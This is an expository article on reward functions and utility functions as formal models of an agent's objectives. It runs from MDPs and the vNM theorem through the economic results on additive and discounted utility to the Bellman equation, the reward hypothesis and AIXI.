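# Reward functions and utility functions as models of an agent's objectives

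## What reward functions and utility functions are

Reward functions and utility functions are two ways to express an agent's objectives in numbers. A reward function assigns a number to each step the agent takes, and the objective is the sum of those numbers over time. A utility function assigns a single number to a whole outcome. Economists mostly use utilities, while reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical signal, mostly uses rewards. AI safety research draws on both. In his 2018 post *Utility versus Reward function*, Stuart Armstrong remarked that groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had built most of their theory on utility functions, while the people training systems used rewards. He asked whether these were different objects or the same thing under two names, which depends on how the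 terms are defined.

### Agents, histories and worlds

An agent is anything that observes and acts on its surroundings, which are called its environment. For example, a robot arm might receive a camera image at every step and then either press a button or wait. The image is its observation, pressing and waiting are its possible actions, and the sequence of observations and actions is its history. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) write the history as o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂ and so on, and define the environment as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation after any history. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action, given the history and the newest observation. The environment and policy together determine how likely every history is.

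A state describes the situation at one moment, in enough detail that knowing the past would not improve a prediction of what comes next. A camera image may leave out some of that detail, such as a motor that is about to overheat. The world is everything that happens from beginning to end, including what the agent never observes. If a wire runs from the button to a lamp in another building, the lamp is part of the world but never enters the arm's history. Two worlds can therefore contain the same history even if the lamp is lit in one and dark in the other.

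Most of reinforcement learning assumes that the agent observes the state itself, and the standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) defines an MDP by its states, its actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the probability of each starting state, a reward function and a discount factor. The paper treats the reward function and discount factor as the objective and the rest as the environment. This split lets us fix an environment and ask which objectives could be written down for it.

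### Rewards and returns

The reward function of an MDP assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to each step from state s to state s′ by action a. This reward is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current step. A history-dependent reward may also depend on earlier steps, so the same button press can earn 1 today and 0 tomorrow. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) argues that real tasks more often have history-dependent rewards, because people tend to describe a task as a series of milestones. Most reinforcement learning papers use "reward function" to mean the Markov kind, but Armstrong's post uses it to mean the history-dependent kind.

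The return of a history is the sum of its rewards, with later ones shrunk by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the arm collects rewards of 2, 0 and 5 on three successive steps. The return is 2 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 5 = 6.05. The same rewards in reverse order give 5 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 6.62, so discounting makes the return higher when the large reward comes early. It also keeps the sum finite when a run never ends. For example, if no reward exceeds 1, no return can exceed 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

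Outcomes usually depend partly on chance, so the objective is the expected return, which is the average return over all possible histories, weighted by their probability under the policy. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything people mean by a goal can be described as maximising an expected sum of rewards.

### Utilities and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Utility theory begins with preferences and derives the numbers from them. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern considered a person choosing between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. They asked when such a person chooses as if she were maximising the expected value of some number. Four conditions turn out to be necessary and sufficient, now known as the vNM axioms. Bowling and colleagues illustrate them with an apple, a banana and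 a piece of chocolate:

1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent. Liking the apple and the banana equally is fine. Having no view at all about how they compare is a violation. (The philosopher Ruth Chang's example of such a gap is justice and mercy.)
2. Transitivity: if she prefers the apple to the banana and the banana to the chocolate, she prefers the apple to the chocolate.
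3. Independence: mixing the same third thing into both options changes nothing. If she prefers the apple to the banana, she also prefers a coin flip for apple or chocolate to a flip of the same coin for banana or chocolate.
4. Continuity: if the banana ranks between the apple and the chocolate, some coin, suitably weighted, makes her indifferent between a sure banana and a flip for apple or chocolate.

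Independence has historically met the most scepticism. Continuity sounds technical, but it also restricts what an agent can prefer. Someone who likes chocolate but would refuse any risk of death to get some violates it, because no gamble between chocolate and death, whatever the odds, is exactly as good to her as staying home.

According to the theorem, a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u on outcomes such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. She need not have this function in mind when she chooses. Continuity lets us work out its values from her preferences. If we set u(apple) = 1 and u(chocolate) = 0, and she is indifferent between a sure banana and a 70% chance of the apple (with chocolate otherwise), then u(banana) = 0.7. She therefore prefers the banana to a fair coin flip between the apple and the chocolate,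 which has an expected utility of 0.5.

The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. If we multiply each utility by 20 and add 10, the utilities become 30, 24 and 10, and the ranking of every lottery stays the same. This is what "unique up to scale and zero point" means, and the same is true of temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. A single utility therefore means nothing by itself. Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 likewise means nothing until we know how rewards combine and which preference the total represents.

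Per-step rewards can be changed in slightly fewer ways than utilities without altering the agent's preferences. Adding 1 to the reward of every step is harmless if all runs have the same length, because every return rises by the same amount. If the agent can end a run early, the extra 1 gives it a reason to continue. In the setting of Bowling and colleagues, where histories differ in length, the only change that preserves preferences is multiplying all rewards by the same positive constant.

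### What counts as an outcome

The theorem doesn't define what an outcome is. This hardly matters when the choice is between fruits, but it matters a great deal for an agent that acts over many steps, and "utility function" is ambiguous until someone specifies the outcomes.

The outcomes that a utility function ranks could be states, such as the state at the end of a run. They could also be histories, which Subramani and colleagues and Bowling and colleagues both use when they apply the vNM axioms to reinforcement learning. In Armstrong's post, they are worlds. Armstrong counts the agent as part of the world, so each world contains one full history of the agent, and worlds can be grouped by the history they share. He also observes that an agent never receives utility the way it receives reward; it only makes some worlds more likely than others.

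A commenter on that post supplied a case where the choice bites. Let w₂ be a better world than w₁, because the people in it are happier, and suppose that the only way from w₁ to w₂ is to kill everybody and put the happier people in their place. A utility function on present states gives w₂ the higher number and therefore favours the killing. Had the outcome been the entire sequence of states, the function could have given a low number to "w₁, then the killing, then w₂" and a high one to "w₂ all along". (The commenter's "worlds" are states in the sense used here, which rather proves the point about ambiguity.)

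The choice of outcomes also determines how much it means to call an agent a utility maximiser. *A simple toy coherence theorem* considers an MDP in which only the final state has value. Some policies are then not optimal for any assignment of values, except the trivial one that makes all final states equally good. If outcomes are histories instead, every policy is optimal for the utility function that assigns 1 to each history in which every action is one the policy might have taken, and 0 to the rest. So "every agent maximises some utility function" is false for final states and true, but almost trivially, for histories. Much of the later dispute over utility functions depends on which kind of outcome each side had in mind.

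### When a function expresses a preference

A function expresses a preference when it ranks policies exactly as the preference does, ties included. Matching the preference only on which policy is best is a weaker condition.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses a textbook grid to show the difference between identifying the best behaviour and ranking the alternatives. The grid is four squares by three, with a goal in one square and a fire in another, and entering either ends the run. "Reach the goal as fast as possible" identifies the best behaviour but doesn't specify whether walking into the fire is worse than standing at the start for ever. Consider two reward functions with a discount below 1. The first gives 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, and the second gives 1 for the goal and 0 for the fire. If moves never slip, the shortest route to the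 goal is best under both. But the first scores walking into the fire below standing still, while the second scores both at zero.

Abel and colleagues also study an intermediate requirement, that every policy in a set of acceptable ones must rank above every unacceptable one. Subramani and colleagues prefer the full ranking because training often fails to find the best policy, and the learner then needs an objective that correctly ranks the imperfect policies it does find. This seems right to me for training, but a full ranking is much easier to get wrong than a single best policy.

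### From Markov reward to preferences without a utility

Suppose the arm's task is to press the button exactly once. It acts for three steps, and the state doesn't record earlier presses. A Markov reward then has only two values, p for a step with a press and w for a step without. If p is larger than w, every extra press raises the return, so pressing three times is best. If p is smaller, never pressing is best. If they are equal, all policies tie. No choice of p and w makes pressing exactly once better than every alternative, although the arm could easily carry out the policy "press once, then wait".

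The failure persists if the arm has no memory and can only press with some fixed probability q at each step. The chance of exactly one press is 3q(1 − q)², which is zero at q = 0 and q = 1 and peaks at 4/9 when q = 1/3. The expected return under a Markov reward is linear in q, so it cannot peak between 0 and 1.

A utility function over histories can represent the task directly. Of the eight possible sequences of press and wait, it assigns 1 to the three that contain exactly one press and 0 to the other five. A history-dependent reward can also represent the task if it is adjusted for discounting. Suppose the agent gets 1 for the first press and −1 for the second, with γ = 0.9. Pressing on the first two steps then returns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, which is more than the 0 for never pressing, though the task treats both equally as failures. A single press is still the best policy, but the ranking below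 it is wrong. Dividing each reward by the discount on its step fixes this. A general method is to reward the agent at each step for the change in utility.

Another remedy is to enlarge the state. If the state includes the step number and a tally with the values "not yet", "once" and "more than once", the repaired reward again depends only on the current step. Fahiem Bacchus, Craig Boutilier and Adam Grove did this in *Rewarding Behaviors* by attaching to each state a formula that tracks the relevant past. *Reward Machines* (2020) uses a small automaton that runs alongside the environment. Because the automaton has finitely many internal states, it can distinguish "once" from "more than once" but cannot keep an exact count of presses in an endless run. Whether a Markov reward can express a task therefore depends on what the designer put into the state.

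Variants of the button task mark out the whole order, from the narrowest form of objective to preferences beyond any utility:

| Form of objective | What the number depends on | A task that calls for it |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | the current step | press as often as possible |
| History-dependent reward | the current step and all earlier ones | press exactly once |
| Utility over histories | the whole history | press infinitely often |
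| Utility over worlds | everything that happens | light the distant lamp exactly once |
| No utility function | (no such number exists) | press with a probability of at least one half |

Each form includes the ones above it as special cases. A history-dependent reward can ignore the past. The return from a history-dependent reward is already a utility function over histories, because it assigns one number to each whole history. A utility function over worlds can assign the same number to all worlds that share a history.

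Utility functions over histories can express more than history-dependent rewards only when runs never end. Suppose some reward gave a return of 1 to every history with infinitely many presses and 0 to every other. The arm could press until its running total of reward passed 2/3, which must happen because pressing for ever would return 1. It could then wait until the total fell below 1/3, which must happen because waiting for ever would return 0, and repeat this cycle for ever. The resulting history contains infinitely many presses, but its total never settles, so it has no return. A utility function over histories can still assign it 1.

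An arbitrary utility function over histories is more general than a Markov reward, but it takes far more numbers to specify. Over 30 steps, the arm has more than a billion possible sequences of press and wait, and the utility function needs a number for each, where the Markov reward needed two. Abel and colleagues give this rapid growth as one reason for studying Markov rewards.

The task in the bottom row is to press with a probability of at least one half, and all probabilities above that are equally good. Pressing with certainty is therefore no better than pressing with a probability of 50%. If each is mixed half and half with never pressing, the probabilities fall to 50% and 25%, and only the first meets the target. Mixing has turned indifference into a strict preference, which violates independence. Subramani and colleagues prove that no utility function over histories can express threshold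 objectives like this one. They also point out that, when only finitely many histories are possible and policies matter only through the histories they produce, any ranking that such a utility function cannot express must violate either independence or continuity. They concede that anyone who accepts both axioms may gain little from going further up the order.

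## When a utility is a sum: results from economics, 1944 to 2003

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 theorem assigns one number to each whole outcome, but it does not imply that this number is a sum, as a return always is. Over the following decades, economists worked out which further conditions make a utility a sum, first for bundles of goods, then for consumption over time and for the welfare of many people. Their results carry over to rewards because time steps are parts of an outcome, just as goods are parts of a bundle.

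### Independence between parts

Suppose a village divides water among three fields, so that an outcome is a list of three amounts (x, y, z). Its utility is additive if there are functions f, g and h such that the village always prefers the outcome with the higher f(x) + g(y) + h(z). When two outcomes give the third field the same amount, h(z) appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. The village can then compare 4 and 9 units for the first two fields with 6 and 6 without knowing what the third field gets. The same holds for any other subset of the fields, and economists call this condition independence. (It differs from the vNM axiom of the same name, which concerns mixing lotteries. There is no chance involved here.)

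A village that maximises its total harvest satisfies the condition if each field's harvest depends only on its own water. If each harvest is the square root of the field's water, amounts of 4 and 9 yield 2 + 3 = 5, while 6 and 6 yield about 4.9, so the village prefers 4 and 9 whatever the third field gets. A village that cares only about its driest field violates the condition. If the third field gets 10, it prefers (6, 6, 10) to (4, 9, 10), because its driest field gets 6 instead of 4. If the third field gets 2, it is indifferent, because the driest field gets 2 either way. No choice of f, g and h reproduces both judgements.

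So an additive utility implies independence. The economist Gérard Debreu proved a converse in 1960, and Wakker's *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (1988) restates and generalises it. A preference has an additive utility if it is complete, transitive, continuous and independent, provided that the amounts can vary without gaps and at least three of the parts affect the preference. Continuity means that a small enough change in the amounts never reverses a strict preference. The functions f, g and h are unique except that we may add a constant to each and multiply all three by the same positive number.

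Why three parts? If we hold one of three fields fixed, there is still a trade-off between the other two, and independence forces that trade-off to stay the same whatever the fixed field gets. If we hold one of two fields fixed, there is nothing left to trade, so independence only means that the village's ranking of amounts for one field doesn't depend on the other. That is too weak. Consider two fields and the utility x(x + y), which rises with both amounts. It makes (1, 5) and (2, 1) equally good, at 6, and also (2, 10) and (3, 5), at 24. If the utility were a sum in disguise, we would have

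f(1) + g(5) = f(2) + g(1) and f(2) + g(10) = f(3) + g(5).

Adding the two equations and cancelling gives f(1) + g(10) = f(3) + g(1), so (1, 10) and (3, 1) would also have to tie, but they are worth 11 and 12. For two parts, the theorem therefore needs an extra assumption, the Thomsen condition, which requires this last tie.

Debreu's theorem for three or more parts covers only preferences over sure outcomes, whereas a reward must also rank lotteries. Suppose a village maximises the expected product xyz, where x, y and z are the amounts for its three fields. It ranks sure outcomes the same way as a village that maximises log x + log y + log z, so a sum can represent that ranking. But consider two lotteries, one with equal chances of (9, 9, 1) and (1, 1, 1), and the other with equal chances of (9, 1, 1) and (1, 9, 1). In both, each of the first two fields has an even chance of 9 or 1. An agent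 that maximises an expected sum must be indifferent between them, because the expected sum depends only on the odds for each field. The village that maximises the expected product prefers the first lottery, which has an expected utility of 41, to the second, which has 9. For a vNM utility to be additive, then, preferences must depend only on the odds for each part, and not on which amounts occur together.

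The robot arm's task of pressing its button exactly once in three steps already fails the independence test. If the arm waits at the third step, "press, wait" is the better way to spend the first two. If it presses at the third step, "wait, wait" is better. The ranking over two steps depends on the third, so no sum over steps can express the task, even with a different reward function for every step. (The reverse doesn't hold in general: when each part has only finitely many options, a ranking can pass the independence test and still not be a sum. As Wakker notes, the exact conditions for finite cases form an infinite sequence of axioms with no straightforward test.)

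### Time as the parts

For consumption over time, economists had long assumed that people are impatient, in the sense that they prefer a given satisfaction sooner. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, derived impatience, for broad classes of consumption programmes, from axioms that never mention it. A programme here is an infinite list (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) with one entry per period. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* sets the postulates out. Besides continuity and some sensitivity to what happens in the first period, they include these three:

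- Non-complementarity: the ranking of options for the first period doesn't depend on what follows, and the ranking of what follows doesn't depend on the first period.
- Stationarity: if two programmes start with the same period, their ranking stays the same when that period drops out and everything else moves one period earlier.
- Boundedness: some programme is at least as good as all others, and some programme is at most as good.

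These postulates don't yet produce a sum. The utility of a programme depends on the utility of its first period and the utility of the rest, but the two could combine in many ways. To get a sum, Koopmans also needed the trade-off between the first two periods to be independent of everything later. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, reduce the core of his 1960 and 1972 analyses to this trade-off condition and stationarity. With some technical conditions, the two hold exactly when the person ranks programmes by

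u(x₁) + γu(x₂) + γ²u(x₃) + …

for some function u and some γ strictly between 0 and 1.

The argument is roughly this. Stationarity extends the trade-off condition from the first two periods to later ones, making all periods independent. By Debreu's theorem, the utility is then a sum V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + V₃(x₃) + …, with a possibly different function for each period. With the first period fixed, the sum V₂(x₂) + V₃(x₃) + … ranks the continuations, and by stationarity V₁(x₂) + V₂(x₃) + … must rank them the same way. Additive utilities are unique up to a common scale (and constants, which we can ignore), so V₂ must be some multiple γ of V₁, V₃ the same multiple of V₂, and so on. Every period therefore has the same function u = V₁, with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on.

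Continuity rules out γ = 1. Let one good period be worth 1 and an ordinary period 0. Continuity requires some constant programme to be exactly as good as (1, 0, 0, …), but with γ = 1 there is none. A constant programme worth 0 per period is worse, while one worth even 0.001 per period overtakes the single good period after a thousand periods and stays ahead, and the same happens eventually for any positive amount. With γ = 0.9, a constant programme worth 0.1 per period is exactly as good, because its total is 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* records a discussion at the Pontifical Academy of Sciences in which Koopmans is reported to have found that planners can do without discounting only over a finite horizon, and that over an infinite one there is no utility function to maximise.

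The return in reinforcement learning has Koopmans's form, with steps as periods and the reward function as u, and it satisfies his axioms. If two histories share a step, its reward cancels when their returns are compared. If they share their first step, r₀ + γG ≥ r₀ + γG′ if and only if G ≥ G′. Anyone who models an objective with a discounted Markov reward therefore assumes stationarity and independence between steps.

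The converse needs more care, because Koopmans assumes that the preference covers programmes in which any period can follow any other. In an MDP, only a step that starts in state s can follow a step that ends there, so the axioms constrain fewer comparisons. Bowling and colleagues avoid this problem by defining goals over all finite histories without reference to an environment. They also include lotteries, and their rewards follow the same kind of recursion, in which a history is worth its first reward plus a discounted value of the rest, but the discount can vary with the kind of step.

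Koopmans's version had a flaw that also matters for rewards. He imposed his axioms on all programmes, and Bleichrodt and colleagues point out that this forces utility to be bounded. Otherwise consumption could grow fast enough to outpace the discounting and make the sum infinite. They repair the theorem by limiting it to programmes for which some constant programme is exactly as good and the very remote future makes little difference. This can exclude programmes with ordinary growth rates. If consumption grows by 5% a period and utility is proportional to consumption, the sum is finite only when 1.05γ < 1, so γ must be below about 0.952, which rules out the common choice of 0.99.

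Bleichrodt and colleagues call stationarity the most critical condition empirically, and people do seem to violate it. Someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. Stationarity implies that removing the common 30 days should not change the preference. Such cases led to hyperbolic discounting models, in which the discount is steep at first and flattens later.

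Independence between periods is also doubtful, because of habits. A year of expensive dinners can change how much a cheap one is worth next year. In *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, Haskell (2026) studies such preferences over a finite horizon and asks how much of the past an agent must remember to evaluate its options. Haskell merges two histories when they end in the same physical state, the agent is indifferent between them under every common plan for the future, and they remain equivalent after any further step. The merged histories give the smallest memory that supports a step-by-step evaluation, which is recursive but need not be a sum. This is state augmentation again, except that Haskell derives the extra state from the preference instead of leaving it to the designer.

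### People as the parts

The parts of an outcome can also be people. By the 1950s many economists had given up on social welfare as a sum of individual utilities, because they doubted that anyone could measure or compare such utilities. Abram Bergson had proposed a general social welfare function instead, whose form each person could choose according to their own values. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, started from this debate and arrived back at a sum. His theorem concerns a fixed, finite group of people and makes three assumptions:

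1. Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the vNM axioms.
2. Society's preferences over the same lotteries satisfy them too. ("Society" can be a single observer who judges on everyone's behalf.)
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. If someone prefers one of them and nobody prefers the other, society shares that preference. Economists call this the Pareto condition.

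It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, with positive weights, possibly plus a constant.

The proof describes each lottery by the list of expected utilities it gives the n people. If two lotteries have the same list, everyone is indifferent between them, so society is too. Society's expected utility can therefore depend only on the list. If two lotteries are mixed half and half, each person's expected utility is the average of what the two lotteries gave her, and so is society's, because society also maximises expected utility. The same holds for any other odds, with a weighted average. A function that preserves averages in this way must be linear, up to a constant, so society's expected utility is a weighted sum of the individual ones. Unlike Debreu's theorem, the result holds for two parts as well as three, because the linearity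 comes from mixing lotteries. Work on agents with several rewards later reused this argument.

Under the theorem, society cannot value equality of utilities for its own sake. Suppose policy A gives Ann a utility of 1 and Ben 0, policy B does the reverse, and policy C gives each of them 0.5. Society is indifferent between A and B. Ann and Ben are both indifferent between C and a coin flip between A and B, so the Pareto condition requires society to be indifferent too. The vNM axioms imply that society is also indifferent between the coin flip and A. Society therefore cannot prefer C to A, even if C looks much fairer.

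Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. Because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary, we can multiply Ann's utilities by 20 and divide her weight by 20 without changing society's ranking. "Equal weights" therefore means nothing until everyone's utilities are on a common scale. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his separate argument for equality. If you judged a policy as if you had an equal chance of being put in the place of any person it affects, your expected utility would be the arithmetic mean of everyone's utilities. Harsanyi thought that rationality required this without any further ethical postulate. That seems too quick, since the equal chance is itself an impartial assumption, though a natural one. The mean and the total can rank policies differently only if the policies affect how many people exist.

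The standard objection, associated with the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark, is that vNM utilities need not measure welfare. They represent a person's choices between lotteries, which depend on her attitude to risk as well as on how well off each outcome would leave her. Suppose welfare can be measured, and everyone is cautious and maximises the expected square root of their own welfare. One policy gives two people welfare levels of 100 and 0, and another gives 36 to each. Total welfare is higher under the unequal policy, at 100 against 72. Harsanyi's sum, with equal weights, adds the square roots and is higher under the equal policy, at 12 against 10. His theorem holds whether or not vNM utility measures welfare, but it supports adding up welfare only if vNM utility is proportional to welfare (up to an added constant). A defender can argue that rational people maximise their expected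 welfare, or can define welfare as whatever vNM utility measures, but the theorem supplies neither premise.

### Impartiality over an infinite future

Koopmans's and Harsanyi's results diverge when the people live at different times. With γ = 0.9, the stream (1, 0, 0, …) is worth 1 and the stream (0, 1, 0, …) is worth 0.9. If each entry is the welfare of one generation, the streams differ only in which generation is well off, and discounting favours the earlier one. A generation fifty steps ahead counts about half of one per cent as much as the present one. Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, held that when people live cannot affect the value of their happiness, and a discounted sum violates this principle.

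Perhaps some other function would do better. It should be impartial, so that swapping entries doesn't change a stream's value, and sensitive, so that raising one entry and lowering none makes the stream better. The swaps must involve only finitely many entries at a time, or the two requirements conflict. Suppose a stream has infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, and one zero becomes a one. Sensitivity makes the new stream better. But it still has infinitely many of each, so an infinite reshuffle turns the old stream into the new one, and full impartiality would make them equally good.

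In *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, Diamond (1965) examined what various axioms for an infinite future imply about impatience. One of his measures of the distance between two streams was the largest difference between them in any single period. With that measure, no complete and transitive ranking of streams is sensitive, continuous and impartial, even if impartiality is required only under finite swaps.

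A short argument shows the conflict. Let stream a start with 0 and then list every fraction from 0 to 1, including both ends, in some order. Let b be the same stream with the initial 0 raised to 1, so b is better than a by sensitivity. Now rearrange a by moving the 1 from the list to the front, 3/4 to where that 1 was, 1/2 to where 3/4 was, 1/4 to where 1/2 was, and the initial 0 to where 1/4 was. Only five entries have moved, so the new stream is exactly as good as a, yet it differs from b by at most 1/4 in any period. With steps of 1/100, the difference is at most 1/100. Streams exactly as good as a can therefore be as close to b as we like, so by continuity b is exactly as good as a, which contradicts sensitivity.

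Continuity is open to question as an assumption, since closeness between infinite streams is a rather artificial notion. In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed that dropping it doesn't help if the ranking has to come from a function. They proved that no function W can assign a real number to every stream and be both impartial under finite swaps and sensitive, as long as each entry can take at least two values, say 0 and 1.

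The proof is a counting argument. Let q₁, q₂, q₃, … be a list of all the fractions between 0 and 1. For every real number r between 0 and 1, let low(r) be the stream whose entry at step n is 1 if qₙ is less than r, and 0 otherwise. Let high(r) be the same stream with its first 0 changed to a 1. By sensitivity, W(high(r)) is greater than W(low(r)), which leaves a gap between the two numbers.

For any larger real number s, the stream low(s) has a 1 wherever low(r) does, and infinitely many more, because infinitely many fractions lie between r and s. The stream high(r) has just one more 1 than low(r). If low(s) has a 0 at that step, swapping two entries of high(r) moves the extra 1 to a step where low(s) also has a 1. Then low(s) is at least as high as high(r) at every step and higher at some, so W(low(s)) is greater than W(high(r)), and the gap for s lies wholly above the gap for r. Every real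 number between 0 and 1 therefore has its own gap, and no two gaps overlap. Each gap contains a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as real numbers, which Cantor proved false.

Nothing in the proof depends on W being a sum. It rules out discounted rewards, history-dependent rewards and arbitrary utility functions over histories alike.

### Finite horizons, overtaking and rankings nobody can write down

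The impossibility disappears if every stream ends by some known step, because a plain sum with γ = 1 is then both impartial and sensitive. An uncertain end can also help. If the world has a 90% chance of continuing after each step, the expected undiscounted total equals a discounted sum with γ = 0.9, so an impartial evaluator would calculate with that discount. Later generations count for less only because they may never exist. The evaluator can't choose this γ, since it is the world's actual chance of continuing. If there is some chance that the world never ends, the impossibility returns.

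Another option is to give up some sensitivity. Reinforcement learning sometimes uses the long-run average reward instead of a discounted sum, and finite swaps don't affect that average. But neither does anything else that happens in finitely many steps. The stream (1, 0, 0, …) has an average of 0, the same as the stream of zeros, and a catastrophe that lasted a million generations wouldn't lower the average if things went well afterwards.

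The overtaking criterion, due to Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, satisfies both demands but is not complete. It ranks one stream at least as good as another if, from some step on, its running total is never lower. The streams (1, 0, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, …) tie because their totals are equal from the second step on. Improving one entry always makes a stream better because it raises every total from that step on. But the criterion cannot rank (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …) against (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …). Their running totals are 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, … and 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, …, so which stream is ahead changes at every step. Bowling and colleagues compare policies in much the same way, ranking one at least as high as another if its expected sum is at least as high at every length beyond some point, so two policies with these rewards would be incomparable too.

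*On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) extends Basu and Mitra's result to show that no function can agree with the overtaking criterion in every case where the criterion gives a ranking, whatever notion of closeness between streams one adopts.

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings that are impartial and sensitive exist. One can start from an incomplete ranking and use the axiom of choice to settle the remaining comparisons consistently, but the axiom guarantees only that a way of settling them exists and doesn't supply a rule for doing so. William Zame and Luc Lauwers later showed that this limitation is unavoidable, because any such ranking would yield a kind of set whose existence can't be proved without some form of the axiom. A designer therefore could not write such a ranking into an agent. For an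 infinite future, moving from a reward to a utility function over whole histories doesn't make impartiality possible, so the failure of discounted rewards on the swap test is not a reason to prefer utility functions.

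## Reward as the definition of a goal in reinforcement learning, 1957 to 2012

Economists derived the discounted sum from axioms about preferences, but reinforcement learning researchers took it from dynamic programming, a method for planning over many steps. The mathematician Richard Bellman set out this method in a 1957 book. A sum was useful in dynamic programming because it lets an agent plan for the long run one step at a time.

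### The Bellman equation

The return from step t onwards is the reward at that step plus the discounted return from the next step:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁

Let V(s) be the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from state s. Taking expectations and choosing the best action gives the Bellman equation, in which the sum runs over the possible next states s′:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

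The equation leaves out rewards the agent has already collected, because they add the same amount to the total for every option. It also leaves out how the agent got to s, because a Markov reward and the next state depend on the past only through s.

Suppose the robot arm's motor is either cool or hot. Pressing the button with a cool motor earns a reward of 2 and makes the motor hot. Pressing with a hot motor earns 1 but burns it out, which ends all reward. Waiting earns nothing and leaves the motor cool. With γ = 0.9, an arm that presses when cool and waits when hot has V(cool) = 2 + 0.9V(hot) and V(hot) = 0.9V(cool), so V(cool) is about 10.5 and V(hot) is about 9.5. Pressing with a hot motor would be worth only 1, so waiting is far better even though it earns nothing immediately. If the rewards and effects of each action are known, V(cool) and V(hot) are enough to choose the best action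 in either state.

Planning backwards from the end also works with an arbitrary utility function over histories, but V then needs a separate value for each of the arm's roughly one billion histories over 30 steps. With an additive Markov reward and the two motor states, V needs only 60 values, one for each state at each step.

They also make it possible to learn from single steps. Suppose the arm estimates V(hot) at 5 and V(cool) at 10. It waits while its motor is hot, receives a reward of 0, and finds that the motor is now cool. By the Bellman equation, this step gives a new estimate of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the hot state, so the arm moves its old estimate of 5 part of the way towards 9. It can do this without knowing the reward function or the transition probabilities, but it must receive the reward.

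### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, stated this working assumption as the reward hypothesis. He proposed that we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected value of "the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal (reward)". A scalar is a single number, so separate scores for, say, speed and safety must be combined into one number to fit the hypothesis.

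Bowling and colleagues explain why the reward hypothesis matters so much. The computer scientist John McCarthy had defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If every goal is a sum of rewards, then an agent that can maximise any such sum is intelligent by that definition, and solving reinforcement learning would be enough to solve AI. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count the hypothesis among the dogmas that have shaped the field.

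Bowling and colleagues later worked out the axioms under which the hypothesis holds. They also point out that the word "received" is ambiguous. The agent might be able to compute the reward from its own observations, or an outside observer, such as the designer, might compute it and send it to the agent. The designer may see more than the agent does, so she could reward the arm for lighting the lamp in the other building even though the arm's camera never shows the lamp and the arm receives only a number.

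### AIXI

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an ideal reinforcement learning agent with unlimited computing power. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) observes that unlimited computation would make perfect chess trivial but would not produce a good driver, because nobody has defined the driving problem precisely. In most real tasks, designers know neither the environment nor the utility function in advance, and AIXI is meant to handle both unknowns.

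AIXI considers every computable environment it could be in, each represented by a program. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler environments get more weight. AIXI discards any program that contradicts its history. Suppose only two programs survive, one of 10 bits and one of 12, and they predict different inputs. The shorter program has four times the weight, so AIXI gives the shorter program's prediction a probability of 80%.

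Because the utility function is unknown, Hutter relies on people to provide the reward. At each step the agent receives an ordinary observation o and a reward r. He expects humans to be part of the agent's environment eventually, and writes that "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". The designers then only have to recognise what they want when it happens, rather than write it down in advance.

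AIXI chooses the action that achieves the maximum in

V(h) = maxₐ Σ ξ(o, r | h, a) [r + V(h, a, o, r)]

where h is the history so far, the sum runs over all possible inputs, and ξ is the share of the surviving weight on programs that produce that input next. This is the Bellman equation with the complete history in place of the state. It has no discount, because Hutter gives the agent a fixed, finite lifetime. No algorithm can compute ξ exactly. Hutter therefore also describes a bounded version that outperforms any other agent limited to running time t and program length l, but its own running time is of the order t × 2ˡ. For programs of only 100 bits, the second factor is already about 10³⁰.

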